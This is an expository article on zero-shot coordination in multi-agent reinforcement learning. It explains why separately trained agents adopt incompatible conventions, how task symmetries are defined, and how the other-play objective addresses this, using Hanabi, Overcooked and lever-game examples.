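# Other-Play and Symmetry-Based Methods for Zero-Shot Coordination

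## Why separately trained agents fail to cooperate

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting an agent to cooperate with a partner it has never trained with. It is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error, from numerical rewards, how to act in a shared environment. Agents that learn a cooperative task together often become very good at it together but do badly with an agent that learned it equally well separately. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, gave the problem its usual formulation and proposed other-play, a method in which an agent trains with randomly relabeled versions of its partner. Other-play and many of its successors use the symmetries of a task, which are the relabelings that leave the task unchanged.

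*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with robots that must avoid running into each other. When two robots approach head-on, they pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both swerve to their own left, but they crash if one goes right and the other left. Nothing in the task favours either side. Two robots that train together start with small random preferences, and whichever side gets ahead early earns more reward, so they choose it more often until they always choose it. Some pairs end up swerving right and others left, and each pair never crashes when its own members meet. When robots from two different pairs meet, half the time their pairs have learned opposite habits, and they crash.

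Each robot has learned its task competently, but it relies on a convention, a way of acting or signalling that works only if its partner follows it too. The seed, the random starting point that distinguishes one training run from another, determined which convention each pair learned.

### The model of a cooperative task

Researchers describe such tasks as decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. At each step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$, which the agents may not see in full. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o^i_t$ that depends on the state, and picks an action $a^i_t$ from its own set of actions. The agents act simultaneously and separately, and their choices together form the joint action $a_t$. A transition function then gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function gives a single number $r_{t+1}$, which all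 the agents share. An episode begins in a state drawn from a fixed distribution and runs for $T$ steps.

An agent cannot act on what it has not seen, so all it has to go on is its action-observation history, the record of everything it has observed and done so far:

$$\tau^i_t = (o^i_0, a^i_0, o^i_1, a^i_1, \dots, a^i_{t-1}, o^i_t).$$

A policy $\pi^i$ for agent $i$ assigns a probability to each action, given this history. A joint policy is one policy for each member of the team, written $\pi = (\pi^1, \pi^2)$ when there are two. Its expected return is the reward that the team collects on average over an episode,

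$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r_{t+1}\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, can make later rewards count for less. Self-play means training or scoring a joint policy with its own members as partners, so self-play training looks for the $\pi$ with the highest $J(\pi)$. In the robots' case that search has two equally good answers, and this is where the trouble starts.

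To measure the trouble, researchers use cross-play: they take agents from separate training runs and score them together. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be joint policies from two runs of a two-agent task. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, define their cross-play return as

$$XP(\pi_A, \pi_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\right].$$

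The first term puts run A's agent in the first seat and run B's agent in the second, and the other term swaps them. Averaging the two terms matters because the players may have different jobs, or one may move first.

Forkel and colleagues also give a small payoff table, which fits the robots well if its three unnamed actions stand for swerving left, swerving right and slowing down. Both robots receive the payoff in the cell for their pair of actions.

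| | left | right | slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **left** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **right** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **slow down** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play finds either "both left" or "both right", and each earns 2. When an agent that goes left is paired with one that goes right, the return is −2 whichever role each takes, so $XP = -2$. In a large population split evenly between the two habits, the average cross-play return is 0. Robots that always slow down earn 1 with any partner, so slowing down is the better habit for a first meeting. However, an algorithm that maximizes $J(\pi)$ will never choose to slow down, because 2 is more than 1.

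Self-play became known for its success in games like chess and Go, where this difficulty does not arise. In a two-player zero-sum game, all optimal policies are interchangeable, so neither player loses anything if the two have learned different ones. An opponent's mistakes don't hurt a player either. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to show how cooperation differs. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for the worst expects a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the human opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent expects the human to help it reach a reward of 8, but it gets 1, the worst possible outcome, when the human makes a different move.

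### What the designers may agree on

People routinely coordinate with strangers they have just met, so there ought to be some way to train agents to do the same. Hu and colleagues ask which learning algorithm several designers should agree to use if they will independently build agents that must interact in cooperative tasks nobody can specify in advance. Their example is a set of firms whose autonomous vehicles meet every day in new traffic situations.

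The designers agree on one algorithm. Each runs it independently on the task, obtains a joint policy for a whole team, and keeps only one member of that team. These agents then play together once, with no time to study one another and revise their policies, and are judged on how well they do.

Limiting designers to agreeing on an algorithm would not restrict them if the algorithm could include "always swerve right". Hu and colleagues rule that out by assuming that the task's states and actions have no labels. The designers have no common name for "right" and can single out an action only by what it does in the task. Hu and colleagues also exclude shared outside knowledge, which people often use to coordinate. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York can each guess at a famous landmark because both know the city. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*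 (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players must pick the same one of five cards without speaking. One training run may arrive at "always pick green" and another at "always pick purple", and without shared names for the colours, no instruction issued in advance can reconcile them.

The 2020 definition of the setting does not mention seeds, but the test relies on them. Hu and colleagues run the same method several times, varying the seed and in some cases the network's architecture, and pair the resulting agents in cross-play. They reason that if runs of one method cannot cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with agents from a different method, let alone with people. Treutlein and colleagues later proposed that the setting should forbid designers to share seeds, parameters or code. Otherwise, two designers who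 ran identical code from the same seed could end up with the same policy, including its arbitrary choices, and pass the test without having solved the coordination problem. Benintendi and colleagues, in October 2026, still follow the common practice of varying only the seed. That is an easier test than the firms' vehicles would face, since rival firms are unlikely to share a codebase, so a good cross-play score between seeds is best read as a necessary but not sufficient condition for zero-shot coordination.

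Zero-shot coordination also differs from the older problem of ad hoc teamwork, where the designer looks for an agent's best response to a given population of partners, whatever their habits. In zero-shot coordination, both sides have prepared to meet a stranger, so they can look for a way of playing that neither would need to explain.

### Hanabi

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from two games. The older testbed is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a benchmark for AI. Unusually, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own.

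The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. With two or three players, everyone holds five cards. On their turn, players do one of these things:

- *Hint.* The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards of that colour or rank in one partner's hand. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
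- *Discard.* The player throws away a card, draws another, and recovers a token for the team.
- *Play.* The player puts down a card. If it comes next in its colour, it joins the stack; if not, it is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after the last card is drawn. Each card on a stack scores a point, for a maximum of 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores 0, but many researchers let it keep the points it had. Hu and colleagues did so when they tested their agents with people, and this choice can change a score considerably.

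Bard and colleagues calculate that a Hanabi team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. Some of these conventions are nearly self-explanatory. If your partner points at one of your cards for no obvious reason, you can probably play it, and *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) observes that people can fall into this habit with no explicit agreement. Other conventions are arbitrary. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, whatever its colour, which no human would immediately understand.

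Agents trained separately can learn different conventions, even with the same algorithm. Bard and colleagues trained a set of agents this way and found that one used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card could probably be discarded, while another used colours to indicate which card to play. In two-player Hanabi, the ten best of these agents scored 20 or more when paired with themselves. They did far worse with each other, and some scored practically zero with every other partner. The scoring rule accounts for part of the drop, because a pair that misreads each other's hints soon runs out of lives and forfeits all its points. The mismatch also depended on the algorithm. A second one, Rainbow, converged on nearly the same strategy in every run, mostly hinting rank to mark the newest card as playable. Bard and colleagues guess that its very short memory left it few strategies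 to choose from. Rainbow scored lower in self-play, however, with 20.64 against 22.73 for the best agent trained with the first algorithm.

### Overcooked

The other game is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll and colleagues built to study cooperation between AI and people. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it. There are five standard kitchens. In Cramped Room, the main difficulty is avoiding collisions, while in Forced Coordination neither cook can finish a soup alone, so they have to pass things across a counter.

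In Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so they have little to tell each other. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that poor cross-play scores in this game came from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. An agent that has only played with its own partner has seen only the situations that partner brings about. If a new partner leaves the plates on a different counter, the agent may freeze, even though it could carry on without any agreement between them.

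Gessler and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar situations explain the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more in self-play that began each episode from a situation collected from games between different runs. No agent trained with a partner from another run, so the runs could not form a shared convention. The gap fell from 61 points to 8 in the Forced Coordination kitchen and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. They conclude that the gap comes mostly from unfamiliar situations. I think this is too strong for a third kitchen, Coordination Ring, where cross-play rose from 96 to 198 but self-play rose too, leaving a gap of 71, down from 118. A low cross-play score therefore does not prove that agents have incompatible conventions, which matters when interpreting results from the original Overcooked.

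Their second version of the game restores a need to communicate. Each cook sees only the squares within a set distance. There are several ingredients, and the game draws a recipe at random and displays it on a block that, in many layouts, only one cook can see. That cook has to convey the recipe to the other by moving in a certain way, leaving items on a counter or, in some kitchens, pressing a button that shows the recipe to both for a small penalty. Starting positions can also be random. In the simpler of the two kitchens with such a button, self-play agents averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 in cross-play. Training from varied starting situations, which had helped a great deal in the old game, raised the cross-play score only to −17. It helped more in a kitchen where the second cook can watch which ingredients the first one picks up, raising cross-play from 36 to 112,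 against a self-play score of 170. Recordings show self-play agents placing an ingredient on the middle counter to signal the recipe, and partners from other runs stalling when they see it or continuing to deliver the wrong dish.

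## What counts as a symmetry of a cooperative task

Swapping the names "left" and "right" throughout the robots' task leaves the task unchanged, as does swapping the names of any two of the five colours in Hanabi. An agent that favours one of these names has therefore made a choice that its partner cannot work out from the task. A definition of symmetry has to specify what "throughout" covers.

### Relabelings that leave the task unchanged

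A symmetry $\phi$ consists of several bijections, which are one-to-one maps from a set onto itself. One bijection relabels the states. Each agent also has one for its own actions and another for its own observations. Together these turn a joint action $a$ into a relabeled joint action $\phi(a)$, and the agents' observations $o$ into $\phi(o)$. The relabeling is a symmetry if, for all states $s$ and $s'$, all joint actions $a$ and all observations $o$,

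$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) &= P(s' \mid s, a), \\
O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s)) &= O(o \mid s), \\
R(\phi(s), \phi(a), \phi(s')) &= R(s, a, s'), \\
b_0(\phi(s)) &= b_0(s).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $P$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, $O$ the probability that the agents observe $o$ in state $s$, $R$ the reward, and $b_0$ the probability that an episode starts in $s$. $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries of the task.

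Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot on a grid that can move in four directions and has a goal in the middle of the room. Flipping the room left to right and exchanging the actions "left" and "right" leaves the task unchanged. So does flipping the room top to bottom and exchanging "up" and "down", or doing both. With the relabeling that changes nothing, the task has four symmetries. A square room would have eight, because quarter turns and reflections across the diagonals would also qualify. Flipping the room without exchanging the actions is not a symmetry, because a step that brought the robot closer to the goal would now take it further away. If the goal were against the middle of the right-hand wall, only the top-to-bottom flip, of the three, would still be a symmetry.

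Hu and colleagues left the condition on starting states out of their definition, but Treutlein and colleagues and Forkel and colleagues both include it. Suppose the robot always starts in the top left corner. In that corner, the mirrored version of its policy does the mirror image of what the original does in the top right corner, where the original never had to start and may have learned nothing useful. The two policies could then earn quite different returns, even though the room looks symmetric.

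When a task has several agents, their relabelings must be compatible. If both of the two approaching robots exchange left and right, a safe pass stays safe, but if only one does, the pass becomes a crash and the reward condition fails.

In Hanabi, any permutation of the five colours is a symmetry. It recolours the deck, hands, stacks and discards, and changes the colour hints to match, so the hint "red" might become "blue". Actions that play or discard a card don't change, because they refer to its position in the hand. The shuffle is just as likely to produce a recoloured deck as the original. There are $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$ such permutations, including the one that changes nothing. Ranks cannot be permuted like this, because the players must build each stack in rank order. Hu and colleagues add the proviso that the players have no side information about the colours.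 For example, a rule sheet that always listed red first would let both players single it out.

### Equivalent policies

A symmetry relabels an action-observation history $\tau^i$ entry by entry, and it relabels a policy by the rule

$$\phi(\pi^i)(a^i \mid \tau^i) = \pi^i\big(\phi^{-1}(a^i) \mid \phi^{-1}(\tau^i)\big),$$

where $\phi^{-1}$ undoes $\phi$. An agent that follows $\phi(\pi^i)$ translates its history back into the old names, looks up what $\pi^i$ would do, and translates that action into the new names. Take the Hanabi agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. Under the permutation that exchanges yellow and blue, their policy becomes one in which "red" and "blue" carry this meaning.

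Relabeling a whole team does not change what it earns:

$$J(\phi(\pi)) = J(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \phi \in \Phi.$$

Treutlein and colleagues prove this by following the episode step by step. The original team is as likely to start in $s$ as the relabeled team is to start in $\phi(s)$. From then on, each observation, action and change of state in the original game has a relabeled counterpart with the same probability, and the rewards are equal. Every game $\tau$ of the original team therefore corresponds to an equally likely game $\phi(\tau)$ of the relabeled team, with the same total reward. The two partners need not come from the same training run. Hu and colleagues note that any two agents score the same together after the same symmetry relabels both of them. Their score can change only if a symmetry relabels one partner and not the other.

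The symmetries of a task form a group, because the relabeling that changes nothing is a symmetry, one symmetry followed by another is a symmetry, and each symmetry has an inverse that is also a symmetry. They therefore sort the joint policies into classes. Two policies are in the same class, or equivalent, if some symmetry turns one into the other. No policy falls into two classes, because if $\pi$ is equivalent to two other policies, one can get from either of them to the other by using an inverse to go back to $\pi$ and then applying a second symmetry.

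Classes differ in size. If a Hanabi policy treats colours differently only in its red-and-yellow convention, its class has 10 members, one for each pair of colours the convention could use. A policy that uses all five colours differently belongs to a class of 120. All members of a class earn the same $J$, so if one is optimal in self-play, they all are. The self-play objective doesn't favour any of them, and the random seed determines which one training reaches.

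Treutlein and colleagues also compare different descriptions of one task, such as two that number its states and actions differently. An isomorphism translates one description into the other without changing how the game works, and a symmetry is an isomorphism from a description to itself. They prove that any two isomorphisms between the same two descriptions differ by exactly one symmetry, so there are as many isomorphisms as symmetries. Two designers who described Hanabi separately would find 120 equally good ways to pair their colours, and the rules would give them no reason to choose one over another.

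### Incompatible symmetry breaking

A joint policy is symmetry-equivariant if every symmetry maps it to itself, so that $\phi(\pi) = \pi$ for all $\phi \in \Phi$. It is then the only member of its class. Otherwise it breaks at least one symmetry. It breaks symmetries incompatibly if, for some $\phi \in \Phi$,

$$J(\pi) > XP(\pi, \phi(\pi)),$$

meaning that the team does worse with an equivalent version of itself than with its own members. A symmetry-equivariant policy can never do this, because $\phi(\pi)$ is $\pi$ and a policy's cross-play return with itself is just $J(\pi)$.

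Breaking a symmetry does harm only when the partner has to match the choice. For example, suppose two robots work in separate rooms and each has to walk around a pillar to reach its goal. If one robot always passes the pillar on the left, it breaks a symmetry of the task, but its partner loses nothing, so the cross-play return with the mirrored version of the policy equals $J(\pi)$.

The payoff table for the two approaching robots, with rows (2, −2, 1), (−2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1), shows the harmful kind of symmetry breaking. If the robots don't swap roles, the table has two symmetries: the one that changes nothing and the one that exchanges the first two actions, left and right, for both robots. No symmetry can exchange the third action, slowing down, with left or right, because only slowing down gives a payoff of 1 whatever the partner does. Exchanging left and right turns the policy "both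 left" into "both right". These policies break the symmetry incompatibly, because an agent from one crashes when it meets an agent from the other.

The average cross-play return is 0 only for a large, evenly split population. It is slightly lower in a small sample because a run is never paired with itself. With five runs of each kind, each run is paired with four of its own kind and five of the other, so the average is about −0.22.

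A symmetry-equivariant policy must treat left and right alike. Let the first robot choose each side with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, and let both slow down otherwise. The chance that both pick a side is $2p \times 2q = 4pq$. In that case they pass safely half the time, for an average payoff of 0. In all other cases they earn 1, so

$$J(\pi) = 1 - 4pq.$$

The most that such a policy can earn is 1, and "both slow down" earns it.

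A symmetry-equivariant agent can still use the labels. In Hanabi, it can respond to a hint of "red" by playing a red card that fits on the red stack, as long as it would do the same with a blue card in the corresponding blue situation. It cannot let "red" mean "play your newest card" and "blue" mean "discard it". When a symmetry leaves an agent's history unchanged but swaps two of its actions, the agent must give both actions the same probability, as the robots do with left and right.

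### Choices that no symmetry connects

Symmetries do not account for every arbitrary choice. In the two-stage lever game of Treutlein and colleagues, two players each pull one of two levers, see what the other pulled, and pull again. Each round pays 1 if they match and −1 if they do not. A pair trained together can earn the maximum of 2 by settling on lever 1 twice, lever 2 twice, lever 1 and then lever 2, or lever 2 and then lever 1. The only way to relabel the levers is to swap them for the whole game. This turns "1, 1" into "2, 2" and "1, 2" into "2, 1", but it never turns a pair that stays into a pair that switches, so the four solutions fall into two classes.

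Policies that respect the symmetry can still be incompatible. Both players can pull a lever at random in the first round and, if they match, either repeat that lever or switch to the other one. Every symmetry of the game maps each of these rules to itself. But if one player repeats and the other switches after a match, they will pull different levers in the second round.

Hanabi has conventions like this too. The Rainbow agents hint a rank to mark the newest card as playable. This convention does not depend on colour, so all 120 colour permutations leave it unchanged. The same would be true of a convention that marks the oldest card instead. Two agents can therefore respect every colour symmetry and still misread each other's hints.

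### Symmetries that swap the agents

In the definition above, each agent keeps its role. Treutlein and colleagues use a broader definition that also allows a symmetry to exchange the agents. Such a symmetry maps each agent's actions and observations to the other's, and the agents swap roles in the relabeled joint policy. It exists only if the agents' positions in the task are interchangeable.

The formula $1 - 4pq$ equals 1 whenever either probability is zero, so only one robot needs to slow down. Suppose that in one run the first robot always slows down while the second picks a side at random, and that in another run the roles are reversed. Both joint policies treat left and right alike, and both earn 1 in self-play. In cross-play, one pairing has two robots that slow down and earns 1, while the other has two robots that each pick a side at random and earns 0 on average. The cross-play return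 is therefore ½. The runs differ in which robot slows down, and exchanging left and right does not account for that difference.

Forkel and colleagues describe the best symmetry-equivariant policy for this table as the one in which both robots slow down. Under their definition, which does not swap agents, it is only one of several best policies. If swapping the robots counts as a symmetry, an equivariant policy must have $p = q$, so the return becomes $1 - 4p^2$ and "both slow down" is the only such policy that reaches 1.

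### The older problem in game theory

Game theorists faced a similar difficulty before anyone trained agents by self-play. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, and "both left" and "both right" each qualify. *Strategic Equilibrium* (Van Damme, 2002) explains that John Nash argued for his concept partly on the principle that a rational prediction should be unique, but many games have more than one equilibrium. A theory that tells people how to play therefore has to select one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general method for selecting it in 1988.

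Harsanyi and Selten's method requires that if two games differ only in their labels, their solutions differ only by the same relabeling. The strategy chosen for a game must therefore respect all of that game's symmetries. Unlike Treutlein and colleagues, they also treated two games as the same if they differed only in the scale on which payoffs are measured, for example if every reward were doubled or increased by 1.

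However, their symmetries are those of a payoff table, and a table can have more symmetries than the game it describes. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a ten-lever version of the two-stage lever game. A natural way to play is to pull a lever at random, repeat it in the second round if you matched, and otherwise choose at random between the two levers that you and your partner pulled. Switching after a match is no longer a competing strategy, because nothing distinguishes the nine other levers.

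Harsanyi and Selten's form of the game instead treats each decision point as having its own set of levers. The payoffs in the second round do not depend on the first, so a symmetry may shuffle the second-round levers while leaving the first-round ones in place. The lever the players just matched on therefore has no special status, and a strategy that respects all the symmetries must pull levers at random in both rounds. Its expected return is −1.6, compared with −0.7 for the natural way to play. For the same reason, players could never learn the meaning of each other's messages over time. Symmetries of the payoff table thus rule out coordination that needs no prior agreement.

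A game's table can also have a symmetry that exchanges the two players, as in an example from *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation*. This symmetry can disappear when the game is written out move by move, because the player who goes first can commit to an option before the other chooses.

Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, came closer to the modern problem by studying people who play the same coordination game repeatedly and want the same outcome. In their approach, as described by Goyal and Janssen (1996) in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, the players have no common language for their actions. A pair of strategies is "attainable" only if each player treats indistinguishable actions alike and players in indistinguishable positions use the same strategy. The players then adopt the best attainable pair. This is close to looking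 for the best symmetry-equivariant policy, where the symmetries include swapping the agents.

As play goes on, players can use its history to tell actions apart. Once two players have matched by luck, both can identify the action on which they matched without a name for it. Haller and Crawford found that players use such precedents to reach and keep coordination. In some of their examples, players choose, with some probability, an action that is worse than another whatever the partner does, in the hope of creating a useful precedent. Haller and Crawford also show that optimal play in this sense is consistent with equilibrium at every stage of the game, so neither player has a reason to abandon it partway through.

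Goyal and Janssen object that players cannot tell from a precedent alone how to follow it. After two players match, they can keep matching by repeating their actions or by alternating between the two ways of matching. Both plans are optimal, but a player who expects repetition will fail to match one who expects alternation. Further matches do not settle which pattern to follow, because any finite record of play fits many patterns that continue differently. Goyal and Janssen conclude that rational players can learn a convention only if another one already exists.

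These same two rules divide the players in the two-stage lever game. The objection is weaker when there are more actions, as the ten-lever version shows, but it can apply again in longer games. Suppose the players pull different levers in the first round and match on one of those two in the second. The other lever then stands out too, so both players could again plan to alternate between the two.

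People do not always find the best label-free way of playing, even when only one exists. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) reports an experiment in which participants learned optimally only when the task demanded little thought and gave them little information. Irrelevant information and a more complicated task both hindered optimal learning.

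## The other-play objective and the case for it

The two robots never learn to slow down with self-play, although that is the best they can do without favouring a side. They learn to with other-play, because Hu and colleagues changed the training objective.

Self-play looks for the joint policy whose members score best with each other:

$$\pi^*_{SP} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

Other-play leaves agent 1 as it is and relabels its partner with a symmetry $\phi$, which is equally likely to be any member of $\Phi$. It looks for the joint policy that scores best on average over these relabelings:

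$$\pi^*_{OP} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; J_{OP}(\pi), \qquad J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

An agent trained this way can rely on its partner to play some version of the strategy they are learning, but not to break the task's symmetries in the same way.

The robots' game has two symmetries, one that changes nothing and one that swaps left and right. If the policy is "both left", the first leaves the partner going left, for a return of 2, and the second sends it right, for a return of −2, so the other-play value is the average, 0. "Both slow down" returns 1 under either symmetry, so it is the better policy by this measure.

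$J_{OP}(\pi)$ is also the average cross-play return between $\pi$ and its equivalent versions. $XP(\pi, \phi(\pi))$ averages two pairings, one with agent 2 relabeled by $\phi$ and one with agent 1 relabeled. Relabeling agent 1 by $\phi$ gives the same return as relabeling agent 2 by $\phi^{-1}$, so the two pairings have the same average over $\Phi$. The gap $J(\pi) - J_{OP}(\pi)$ is therefore the average return a team loses when an equivalent version of one member replaces that member.

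### Relabeling one agent or both

Although the objective relabels only one agent's policy, Hu and colleagues prove that $J_{OP}(\pi)$ equals the expected return when both agents' policies are relabeled independently at random. The proof uses two facts. Relabeling both agents by the same symmetry leaves their score unchanged, and, because the symmetries form a group, following each symmetry in $\Phi$ with one fixed symmetry gives every member of $\Phi$ exactly once. In Hanabi, for instance, exchanging red and blue after each of the 120 colour permutations produces the same 120 permutations in a different order.

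The derivation then takes two steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
J_{OP}(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_2}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi_2(\pi^2))\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\big[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi^2)))\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\big[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2))\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows from applying an extra random symmetry $\phi_1$ to both agents, which cannot change their score. For any $\phi_1$, the combination of $\phi_2$ and $\phi_1$ is equally likely to be any symmetry in $\Phi$, so we can replace it in the third line with a single random symmetry independent of $\phi_1$. This step requires all the symmetries to be equally likely.

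The last line describes two agents who each draw a relabeling privately before the episode starts and keep it until the end. Hu and colleagues call this a uniform mixture of relabeled policies. Other-play therefore finds the policy whose uniform mixture earns the most.

Treutlein and colleagues make this result rigorous by turning the mixture into a single policy. They call the operation the symmetrizer and write it $\Psi$. The symmetrized policy gives each action the probability that an observer would assign to it after seeing the agent's history $\tau^i$ but not which relabeling the agent drew:

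$$\Psi(\pi)^i(a^i \mid \tau^i) = \sum_{\phi \in \Phi} P(\phi \mid \tau^i) \; \phi(\pi^i)(a^i \mid \tau^i).$$

The weight $P(\phi \mid \tau^i)$ is the probability that the agent drew $\phi$, given what it has done so far. The weights matter in tasks with several steps. Suppose that a player in the two-stage lever game has the policy "pull lever 1 twice". The relabeled version is "pull lever 2 twice". Both are equally likely at the start, so the symmetrized player first pulls a lever at random. If it pulls lever 1, it must have drawn the relabeling that changes nothing, so it pulls lever 1 again. The symmetrized player therefore always repeats its first choice, whereas averaging the two versions separately in each round would produce a player that picks at random twice.

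Treutlein and colleagues prove that $\Psi(\pi)$ is always symmetry-equivariant and that

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = J(\Psi(\pi)).$$

A symmetry-equivariant policy has the same return in self-play and in other-play. The highest possible other-play value is therefore the highest return any such policy can achieve.

### Training with random relabelings

Hu and colleagues implement other-play by changing the environment. At the start of each training episode, each agent $i$ gets a symmetry $\phi_i$, drawn uniformly from $\Phi$ and independently of its partner's. The agent then observes and acts in a copy of the task relabeled by $\phi_i$, and a translation step connects the copies to the underlying game. Neither agent knows its own relabeling or its partner's. Since the rules are the same in every copy, any self-play learner can be used without modification.

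Suppose the partner in a Hanabi game holds a red 1 and nobody has started the red stack. If the first player's relabeling turns red into blue, that player sees a blue 1 and an empty blue stack, and hints "blue". The translation step turns this into a hint of "red" in the real game. If the partner's relabeling turns red into green, the partner learns that the card is green and sees that the green stack is empty, so the hint keeps its literal meaning. A private code is unreliable under the same relabelings. If the players try to use "red" and "yellow" hints to mean "play your newest card", a hint that the first player gives as "red" is equally likely to reach the partner as any of the five colours. The partner would read the code correctly only two times in five, so the code earns too little reward for training to reinforce it.

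Hu and colleagues describe this as a special kind of domain randomization, which trains a system on randomly varied versions of its environment so that it learns to ignore the variation. For example, an object detector should recognize an object from any camera angle. Other-play works because the relabelings differ between the agents. If both agents got the same random relabeling in each episode, this would be ordinary domain randomization, and the training would still reward arbitrary conventions. Two robots that always go left would both go right whenever the labels changed, and would still earn 2 every time. The same holds in any task, so the best policies would be exactly those of self-play.

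Random relabeling also supplies any randomness the agents need. Other-play, as Hu and colleagues define it, is self-play in a modified Dec-POMDP where the relabelings are a hidden random part of the environment. Every Dec-POMDP has an optimal deterministic policy, so a learner that produces only deterministic policies is sufficient.

Treutlein and colleagues show that this stops being true if symmetries may also swap the agents. In their example, a one-step game with two actions, the players earn 1 if they choose different actions, −½ if both choose the first and −1 if both choose the second. The players are interchangeable, so the best equivariant policy has each choose the first action with probability 4/7, which earns 1/7 on average. If they learn fixed actions, randomly swapping seats gives each player at best a 50% chance of either action, which earns only 1/8. No modified Dec-POMDP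 can reproduce this objective, because any such Dec-POMDP would have an optimal policy with fixed actions.

Treutlein and colleagues therefore train with a policy gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly and so can learn to randomize. In the two-stage lever game, both players use the same network and get no information about which seat they occupy. This makes their policies identical, so training only has to relabel the levers.

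### The lever game

Hu and colleagues introduce other-play with a game in which you and a stranger each choose one of ten levers without communicating. You earn 1 point if you both pick the same lever and nothing otherwise. All the levers are alike, so you can only pick at random, and you match with probability 1/10, for an expected reward of 0.1.

Now suppose that one lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine still give 1. Two players who pick at random among the nine match with probability 1/9, for an expected reward of about 0.11. However, only one lever gives 0.9, so both players can identify it without a name for it, and they earn 0.9 every time if they both choose it.

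Other-play reaches this answer through the game's symmetries. Any rearrangement of the nine 1-point levers leaves the game unchanged, so $\Phi$ has $9! = 362{,}880$ members, none of which moves the 0.9 lever. If a policy always pulls a particular 1-point lever, its relabeled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so its other-play value is 1/9. If it always pulls the 0.9 lever, the partner does too, and its value is 0.9. In self-play, every 1-point lever earns 1, so self-play never settles on the 0.9 lever.

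The unusual lever does not have to be nearly as good as the others. Let it pay $u$, and let both players choose it with probability $p$ and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. They both choose the unusual lever with probability $p^2$ and earn $u$. They both choose among the other nine with probability $(1-p)^2$, and then match one time in nine for a reward of 1. The expected reward is

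$$V(p) = u\,p^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-p)^2.$$

This function is convex in $p$, so its maximum between 0 and 1 is at one of the ends. At $p = 1$ the players earn $u$, and at $p = 0$ they earn 1/9. Other-play therefore picks the unusual lever if $u$ is more than 1/9 (0.2 would be enough, for example), and otherwise picks among the nine. Letting the two players use different probabilities does not help, because the best result is still $u$ or 1/9. The threshold depends on the number of alternatives. If only two levers paid 1, the unusual one would have to pay more than ½.

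*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) similarly concludes that players who limit themselves to symmetry-equivariant policies and maximize their payoff will both converge to the 0.9 lever. Equivariance alone would not be enough. Picking at random among the other nine levers is also equivariant, so the players also have to find the policy with the higher payoff.

Because the curve is U-shaped, whether a learner finds the best policy can depend on its starting point as well as on the objective. When $u = 0.9$, the curve is lowest at $p = 1/9.1$, or about 0.11. A learner that starts by pulling all ten levers equally often has $p = 0.1$, slightly below that. Against a partner who picks uniformly, each 1-point lever earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns only 0.09, so small improvements lead towards the nine levers and a final reward of 1/9.

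Hu and colleagues nevertheless report that other-play agents settled on the 0.9 lever. They trained other-play and self-play agents with 30 seeds, using the exact gradient. The other-play agents earned 0.9 both in training and when paired with agents from other runs. The self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

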